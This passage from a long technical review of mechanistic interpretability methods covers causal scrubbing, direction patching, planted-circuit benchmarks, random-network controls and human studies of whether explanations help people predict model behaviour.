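Here λ is the strength of the signal. A value of 1 is normal, 0 means the signal no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 means it favours the opposite answer. "Own" is what the part contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. In the intact model the part contributes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts against the answer. With the signal gone it contributes 1, which supports the answer. An ablation would make the part look like a backup that had switched on, even though its contribution is the same linear function of λ in both cases.

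Ahmad and colleagues could test 81 later parts in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. In the indirect-object circuit, the method could test ten heads. Seven fitted a line, all of them opposing the signal, and three did not fit. The explanation is also consistent with what Wang and colleagues saw in 2022, when one of the negative heads began to support the right name after they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight-line response only for signal strengths between −1 and 1.

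### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues tested which heads matter separately from what each head does. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang's team also worked, published *Causal Scrubbing*, which tests both at once. The method starts with an explanation of the network precise enough to imply which activations are interchangeable, then swaps those activations.

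Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher believes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant.

1. Write the account as a diagram that links A, B and D to the steps of a small program. Anything without a link counts as irrelevant.
2. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and start at the output. For each linked part, pick another input at random on which its step gives the same result. For A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
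3. Use the part's activation from that other input, and treat the parts that feed into it in the same way, back to the start of the network. Give irrelevant parts such as C activations from inputs chosen entirely at random.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure the loss, a number that is higher when the network predicts worse. If the account is right, these exchanges should barely change it.

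The result is usually a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss after scrubbing) / (baseline loss − loss of the full model)

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. According to the account, two heads check that the sequence begins with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Measured against a baseline of the loss with randomly shuffled labels, the account recovered 88% of the loss when it also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head, and 72% when it specified both. More specific accounts allow more activations to be exchanged, and the test of the last one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

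The second test examined induction heads in a two-layer model. Researchers often describe these heads as continuing a repeated pattern, predicting B after the tokens A B … A. A simple version of this account recovered only 35%. A revised version recovered 86% by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, adding routes for information from the first layer, and treating three first-layer heads as special cases. The revised version is much harder to state in a sentence, which suggests that the popular description leaves out a good deal.

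A wrong account can still pass if two properties always occur together in the data, because the method cannot show which of them a part detects. An account can also score too well if it leaves out parts that suppress the behaviour. For example, ignoring the negative name movers would make the remaining heads look more effective, which could hide that something else is missing from the account.

The method has had limited influence. In later comments on the post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, called Redwood's results from scrubbing the indirect-object circuit mediocre and said that the negative results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability. He thought other researchers had not adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it successfully on very small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic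 held up well.

### Why 98% can be a low score

In the 2023 forum debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who also helped develop the method, argued to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that these percentages of loss recovered mostly reflect easy predictions. Much of a model's advantage over a crude baseline comes from learning common words and basic grammar. They said that, by this measure, GPT-2 small is already most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4.

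Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline loss is 6.00 and a strong model's loss is 2.00. An explanation that recovers 98% of the difference leaves a loss of 6.00 − 0.98 × 4.00 = 2.08. If a much weaker model also has a loss of 2.08, the explanation may cover only what the weaker model can do and nothing that makes the stronger one interesting or dangerous. The sceptics estimated that recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, but said this figure was rough and needed checking. They suggested converting the remaining loss into the amount of computation needed to train a model with that loss, which would give more weight to the last few percentage points.

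Nanda found the point compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He suggested that the important difference between two such models may lie in a few places where one is right and the other wrong, which a researcher could study directly. He also argued that ablations are clumsy because replacing activations creates combinations that never occur in normal use, and this disruption may cause some of the lost performance. The other side saw no reason to prefer this to the simpler explanation that the researchers' account of the network was wrong.

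Both objections have some merit, and an experiment could distinguish between them. If disruption causes the loss in performance, retraining the rest of the network around the explanation should restore much of it. Nanda was open to this in principle but noted that it has its own difficulties. One is that the retrained network might learn to compute what the explanation leaves out.

### The dispute over patching a direction

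Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer's activations, replacing only the component along it. If the output changes as expected, they may conclude that the network stores the relevant property along that direction. They often find the direction by searching for the one with the largest effect.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. In an invented example, a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when a property is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses this neuron. The second affects the output but is 0 on every normal input. The activations are (1, 0) with the property and (−1, 0) without it, and the output is the same either way.

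Patching the direction that points equally along both neurons, from an input with the property into one without it, adds (1, 1) and turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This activates the second neuron and changes the output, although the network never uses this layer to convey the property. Patching both neurons completely would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. Makelov and colleagues reported directions of this kind in GPT-2 small, including on the indirect-object task.

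In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues accepted that such cases are possible but objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had observed in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

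Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how often such cases mislead people who study real networks, and an example with two neurons can't show that. The example does justify the small extra effort of patching the whole layer too, as a precaution. If patching one direction has a large effect and patching the whole layer has none, researchers should examine the direction further before giving it a meaning.

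### The same circuit in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2022 circuit as a reference. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied the three criteria from the original study to the model at successive stages of further training. Other retests show more clearly what the original account leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new sentences, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while its agreement with the model's correct choices fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

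They then traced the larger circuit's 137 new errors. Inserting its altered S-inhibition signal into the original name movers was enough to produce the wrong name in 120 of them. This supports the original account of how S-inhibition heads and name movers work together. But the signal also depended partly on the object in the sentence, which plays no part in the three-step procedure of listing names, discarding repeats and outputting the remainder. When the added heads received information about a snack instead of the actual object (a bone, for example), the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters.

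It is also unclear how far the circuit generalizes beyond the original sentences and model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits in GPT-2 for variants of the task, keeping 5% of the connections. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.42, depending on which sentences were used to find and test them. On the plain two-person sentences, a circuit found using sentences with added filler scored higher than the circuit found using the plain sentences themselves. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random starting point. In GPT-2 small, at least three heads were needed to reach the paper's sufficiency threshold of 0.9, and the best pair scored 0.466. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair of heads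 reached the threshold.

These small sets are consistent with the list of 26 heads, since a set that is sufficient for the behaviour can omit much of what the model normally uses. A circuit's size therefore depends on the question the researcher asks. Researchers have built benchmark networks with known circuits partly because GPT-2 small has no known correct circuit to check results against.

### A head can matter under more than one description

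Both sides in the 2023 debate agreed that a list of important heads and connections is not yet an explanation. An intervention also gives evidence about a head's role only on the inputs that the researcher tests. For example, earlier work had described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences, but in the indirect-object circuit they help to signal the position of a repeated name. Removing them from the circuit shows that they contribute, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how they produce this signal.

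In 2022, researchers described head 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the logits of names. McDougall and colleagues later studied it on ordinary text and described it as a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict, if that token has already appeared. In the 2023 debate, Nanda reported that this newer description accounted for 77% of the head's effect, or 30 to 40% when the researchers specified the mechanism more closely. The original experiments were sound and correctly showed that the head lowers the right name's logit. But when the model is about to repeat a name, suppressing names and suppressing repeated predictions have almost the same effect, so removing the head on those sentences could not show which description was better.

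## Tests on networks with a known mechanism and on random networks

Because GPT-2 small has no known correct circuit, researchers also test methods on networks where they know what a method should find. They can build a mechanism into a network and check whether the method recovers it, or randomise a network's weights and check whether the method still appears to find one. If the network is small enough, they can also use a computer to list the candidate explanations and count how many pass the usual tests.

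### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher writes the program in a language whose operations correspond to ones a transformer can perform. For example, a program might compute, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One step marks whether each token is an x, and another averages those marks up to that position. The compiler turns the averaging step into an attention head and reserves separate directions in the activations for each variable, so the researcher knows what each part of the network does.

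In 2023, Conmy and colleagues found that the algorithm ACDC fully recovered the circuit of a compiled toy model. ACDC tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the output. But compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, their variables do not share directions, and they have no backup heads like those in GPT-2 small. A method that works on them may therefore still fail when features overlap, though failure on a compiled network is a sign of a serious problem.

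### Causal abstraction

More realistic benchmarks use causal abstraction, a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Under this definition, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

One example task is deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A candidate algorithm computes P (whether the first two objects match) and Q (whether the last two match), then answers "yes" if P and Q are equal. A researcher who thinks a certain group of neurons stores P can test this as follows.

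1. Choose a base input, such as (red, red, blue, green). Here P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input on which P differs, such as (red, blue, green, green), where P is false.
3. In the algorithm, give P its value from the source and leave the rest of the base input alone. P and Q are now both false, so the algorithm answers "yes".
4. In the network, copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network also answers "yes".
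5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The swaps in causal scrubbing should leave the output unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also test whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The value P may be spread over many neurons that also store other things. To allow for this, researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activations h as a new list of numbers. They swap some entries of the new list and convert it back:

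h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the entries for P taken from φ(h_source))

In distributed alignment search, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, the computer adjusts φ until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The original version allows only linear maps, in effect rotations of the activation space, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions.

### Trained networks with a planted circuit

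Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used interchange interventions to train *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They chose where each variable should be in a network, then adjusted the weights until swaps there had the right effect. They also trained the parts outside the circuit to have no effect on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network than compiled weights do. One network in the collection has a planted version of the indirect-object circuit. Discovery methods differ in how well they recover the planted circuits, so the collection can be used to rank the methods.

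*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. One half of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits. The best methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients or learn which connections to keep. The other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best at this, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

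These results may not carry over to a new model. InterpBench trains its networks so that parts outside the planted circuit don't affect the output, but in GPT-2 small other heads can take over when researchers remove the main ones. A planted network is also built to have a compact circuit, and many behaviours of a large model may have no such circuit. The ordinary models in MIB avoid this problem, but their correct circuits are unknown, so the benchmark has to score proposed circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. A high rank there shows that a method scores better than other methods, but the score can still be misleading.

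### Counting all the explanations of a small network

A planted circuit is useful for checking explanations only if no other explanation is also correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

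The first search started with circuits. It tested every possible sub-network in isolation and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these, it listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with their activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

For the second search, the team first wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. They then looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate gates, and required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms met this requirement, in 159 different placements.

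These explanations differ much more in some cases than in others. In another network of the same size, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. To interpret it as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.321, the neuron is "on" only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. With a cut-off of −0.003, it is "on" unless both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. The two interpretations lead to different accounts of the later neurons, but describing the neuron as counting the 1s in the input would cover both.

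Some interpretations differ even less. One later neuron in the same network can be read as either an OR gate or a copy of its first input. These readings disagree only when the first input is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens because the first input comes from a NAND gate and the second from a NOR gate. In that network, the search found a passing placement for only four of the 56 formulas that compute XOR in up to three steps.

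The total therefore overstates the number of seriously different explanations, but even four would mean the explanation is not unique. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained the networks on various logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. These counts exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and those from the circuit search are lower bounds because it covered only the sparser circuits.

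Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, and the decline was significant up to four gates. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so the data can rule out few explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, but it also has far more parts that could form alternative circuits.

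The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its first hidden layers had 128 neurons each, and its last hidden layers had three each. The narrow end alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with any valid circuit in the wide part, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if the wide part has at least one. This shows that multiple circuits can exist in a larger network, but it is little evidence of how common they are in one without such a narrow end.

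### Does it matter if several explanations pass?

Méloux and colleagues allow for more than one explanation. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over patching a direction in this way, since Wu and colleagues replied in part that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

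This is less reassuring when an explanation has to hold outside the tested conditions. Two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested input but differ on a new one. If one implies that a model will refuse a dangerous request and the other implies that it won't, a user needs to know which is right.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always identify a single one, because several circuits in the experiments were equally sparse. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest that an explanation should also address the parts it leaves out and justify omitting them by their causal effects. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria at once.

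*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the problem in statistical terms. An interpretability task consists of a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a way to measure errors. The average error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions of [distance between the network's answer and e's answer]

The task is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same when they differ only in ways researchers have agreed to ignore. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

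If the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit the same data, researchers should restrict them. If the network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, researchers need to test it in more ways, for example with interchange interventions as well as ablations. Using fewer tests can't help when some explanation already fits perfectly, because every other perfect explanation will still fit and others may start to fit too.

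### Random networks as a control

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

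Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had already introduced a similar control for neural networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. The researchers randomised the classifier's weights and found that some methods still produced convincing maps. Those methods were behaving partly like edge detectors, which can outline a bird without any training on birds. Other methods passed the check.

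*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replaces the salmon with BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for patterns related to whether a review was positive. Many patterns looked significant without correction for the number of tests. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

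Correcting for multiple tests removes the chance patterns, but the probe is a harder case because it may have found something real. A random network still gives different activations to "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn to tell them apart, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment. We can catch this mistake by comparing the probe with the same probe on a random network, but not by comparing it with guessing.

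A researcher can test a method by applying it to the trained network and to B versions with random weights, then counting how often a random version scores at least as well. If none does, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible, which is about 0.048 for 20 random versions. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent size of others. Milder controls include randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random or using a partly trained version of the model. These controls test for different things. For example, a finding that is stronger in the trained network than in the random ones might still be present halfway through training, before the model can do the task.

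### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers also published the weights from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the normal models, the untrained ones, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they randomised everything except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent the tokens. In another control, each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the input no longer showed which token it was.

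For each autoencoder, they picked 100 features at random and had a language model write an explanation of each. They then showed the language model text with certain tokens marked and asked whether the markings fitted the explanation. The resulting score ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

On the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while those for the control with inconsistent embeddings were close to chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider on smaller models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores could distinguish the two. The score was therefore less informative on the larger models, where researchers most need it.

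One reply is that the autoencoders may have been right. Language already has a sparse structure, since any given word or concept is absent from most passages, and a random network can pass that structure along. Suppose that an input x is a mixture D of a few active features z, plus some noise. After multiplication by random weights W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The features z stay the same, and only the directions that represent them change. A sparse autoencoder that recovers z has found real structure, but that structure comes from the text. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small artificial examples. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not establish which effect explains the language-model results.

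Features from trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. For each feature, the researchers took p_t as the share of its activation that fell on token t and calculated the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random networks, entropy was generally lower, and features did not become more complex with depth. Entropy alone does not measure quality, because features in the control with inconsistent embeddings also had high entropy. They fired on many different tokens because they had little to do with the text.

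Many of the features in the random networks thus just fire on a particular word. An explanation that says so is correct and easy to check, so it deserves a good score, but it reveals nothing about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues object to using the average score as evidence that sparse autoencoders find more than this in trained models, though they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing more.

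### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Causal abstraction might seem safer than these scores, because it tests what happens when researchers intervene. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that it has a similar weakness if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under some conditions:

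- The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, and its conditions help explain why. If every input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations, assign the value that the algorithm would have for that input, and convert a swapped value back into activations that produce the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

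The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so the team trained maps of increasing complexity on several tasks. On the indirect-object task, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. A map made from a small reversible neural network reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. It also worked well on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

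In a task that compares two pairs of objects, the most complex maps scored over 80% on a small network with random weights. A different algorithm for that task, which copies the first object before computing the answer, scored around 50% even with a non-linear map. The researchers think this map was too small, so in practice a complex map does not automatically fit every algorithm.

Restricting the maps makes the test more informative. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own ability, while the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. In the network that compares pairs, linear maps did worse in the last layer, which suggests that P and Q had become harder to separate there. Non-linear maps did not show this difference between layers.

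Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss any features that networks store non-linearly, and there is evidence that such features exist. If they allow more complex maps, they need a rule for how complex is too complex, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled one. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the answer. Researchers had a similar argument about probes some years earlier and did not resolve it.

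Testing on new material partly solves this problem. The learned map for the indirect-object task did badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. A map that captures a variable for word order should work for any names, so the failure suggests that this one had memorised details of the training names. The original test also used new sentences, but with the same names as in training. Holding back some examples is therefore not enough if they resemble the training data too closely.

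### Passing both kinds of check

A method can always include the planted circuit by reporting every part of a network, and can pass every test on random networks by reporting nothing. A useful method therefore has to recover the planted parts, leave out the others, and score much lower on a random network than on a trained one. For example, if a method's features score 0.80 on a trained network and 0.78 on a random one, training accounts for very little of the 0.80.

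The finding must also hold for inputs that differ from the training examples in any way the explanation treats as irrelevant. For example, an explanation based on word order should still hold when the names change.

Among the methods above, distributed alignment search with linear maps comes closest to passing these tests. In MIB, it was the best method for locating variables, and its accuracy on the indirect-object task roughly followed what the model had learned. But someone still has to propose the algorithm it searches for, and a good score for one algorithm does not rule out another. A trained network could score higher than all of its random versions and still fit several incompatible accounts. To choose between them, researchers need an input or intervention for which the accounts predict different results.

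## Experiments with people and language models as judges of explanations

If the purpose of an explanation is human understanding, researchers can test it on people. The easiest way is to ask readers whether the explanation makes sense, and a harder way is to ask them to predict what the network will do. The two tests can give very different results, because people are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism.

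### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. This effect, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was stronger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

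People may overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. A reader of circuit research could make a similar mistake. "Name mover heads copy the right name" describes what those heads achieve, and it can seem clear to someone who doesn't know how the weights do the copying or when it fails.

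Expertise does not seem to protect people from the illusion, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, mentions the view that scientists may not be so different from laypeople in this respect, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the possibility deserves to be taken seriously. Experiments on zippers show that a feeling of understanding is weak evidence of understanding, though they can't show how often interpretability researchers fool themselves. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends formal models and preregistration (recording hypotheses and planned tests before seeing the data). Both make it harder to adjust a vague account afterwards.

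### Can people predict what a model will do?

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how much explanations improve such predictions. They used two small neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

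In the forward test, participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output on an edited version of the input, first without explanations and then with them. The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

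Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum. Anchor gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The prototype method shows a similar known example, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. The composite method combines all four. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, with the same responses grouped first by dataset and then by test.

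| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on the income records and the prototype method on the counterfactual test produced statistically significant changes. Even these two results are modest evidence, because 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average if no method worked. The study was also small, with 2,166 responses and most margins of error between 8 and 12 points, so some of the other methods may have effects too small for it to detect.

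In one failure, the model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave only that word as its explanation. Participants had to predict whether the rating would change when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", but Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet". An explanation can therefore be correct about the original input without helping people predict the model's output on an edited one.

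Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, although they did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The data do not rule out a small relationship, but asking people to rate explanations would be a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

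These methods explain single predictions and give little information about a network's parts, so the results don't show whether circuit explanations would do better. Good predictions by the judges would not establish a mechanism either.

### Larger image models were no easier to understand

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, applied a similar test to individual units inside image networks. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and had to choose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic feature visualisations.

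The team tested nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The models also differed in design and training data, which ranged from one million to 400 million images. The team picked units at random, 84 per model in the main comparison, which avoids the cherry-picking that weakens many case studies. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

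With real photographs as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so we would expect this score if they knew the answer in 60% of cases and guessed in the rest. The score hardly varied with the size of the model or its training data, and participants did no better on any other model than on GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for every model the team tested them on.

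The 80% also came from the easiest version of the task, in which one new photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. The change was fair because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate kind of behaviour at the top. The participants had learned to recognise the extreme cases but could not predict the unit's ordinary behaviour.

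The study gives good evidence that larger image models do not become easier to understand one unit at a time, but it does not show that they become harder to understand in general. The largest model tested had 89 million parameters, and the method assumes that each feature corresponds to a single unit. If a network spreads its features over many units, people could do badly on this test even though they would understand the network if it were divided into different parts. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge the single-unit assumption and say that other explanation methods could give different results.

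### Why top-activating examples mislead

The same problem is more deceptive in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT by reading the ten sentences that most activated each one. The top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs when the data came from Quora questions. They described historical events and began with dates when the data came from one set of Wikipedia passages, and they described characters taking out objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie, when it came from novels. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and probably mislabeled the neuron.

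The researchers repeated this for 25 randomly chosen neurons and four datasets. Annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found one in 80% of the neurons' top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. But the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Random directions in the activation space had patterns about as often as neurons, in 82% of cases, so a clear pattern does not show that a neuron is a natural unit of the network.

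The datasets are part of the cause. Each covers a narrow range of English, and BERT's activations for the sentences in each dataset are distinctive. The highest-scoring Quora question may have little in common with the highest-scoring line from a novel, even if their activations are similar.

That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. BERT also places similar sentences close together. If one question about a song lies far along some direction, its neighbours probably will too, and many of them will also be questions about songs. The top ten then share a topic even if the direction does not represent that topic. In support of this, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's top sentences overlapped more with those sentences' nearest neighbours when annotators had considered the neuron meaningful.

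Annotators also saw patterns that may not have been there. One reported 0.56 patterns for each direction examined and another reported 1.6.

Ten sentences are only about 0.006% of the 164,246 in the Quora dataset, and all ten come from one extreme of the activation range. A fairer sample would include sentences from the whole range and from several datasets, and it might still reveal something real. On a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words the team examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce.

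### Scoring explanations with a language model

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is small. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the participants with GPT-4. Their method resembles a simulatability test with a language model in the role of the person. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe how it works:

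1. An explainer model sees passages of text together with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A simulator model sees the description and some text, but not the neuron's activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
3. The computer compares the predictions with the real activations.

The main score is a correlation:

score = correlation(predicted activations, real activations)

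A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship with it. This shows whether the description predicts when the neuron fires, but not whether the errors matter to the rest of the network. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the neuron's activations with the predictions and measuring how much the model's output changed:

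ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

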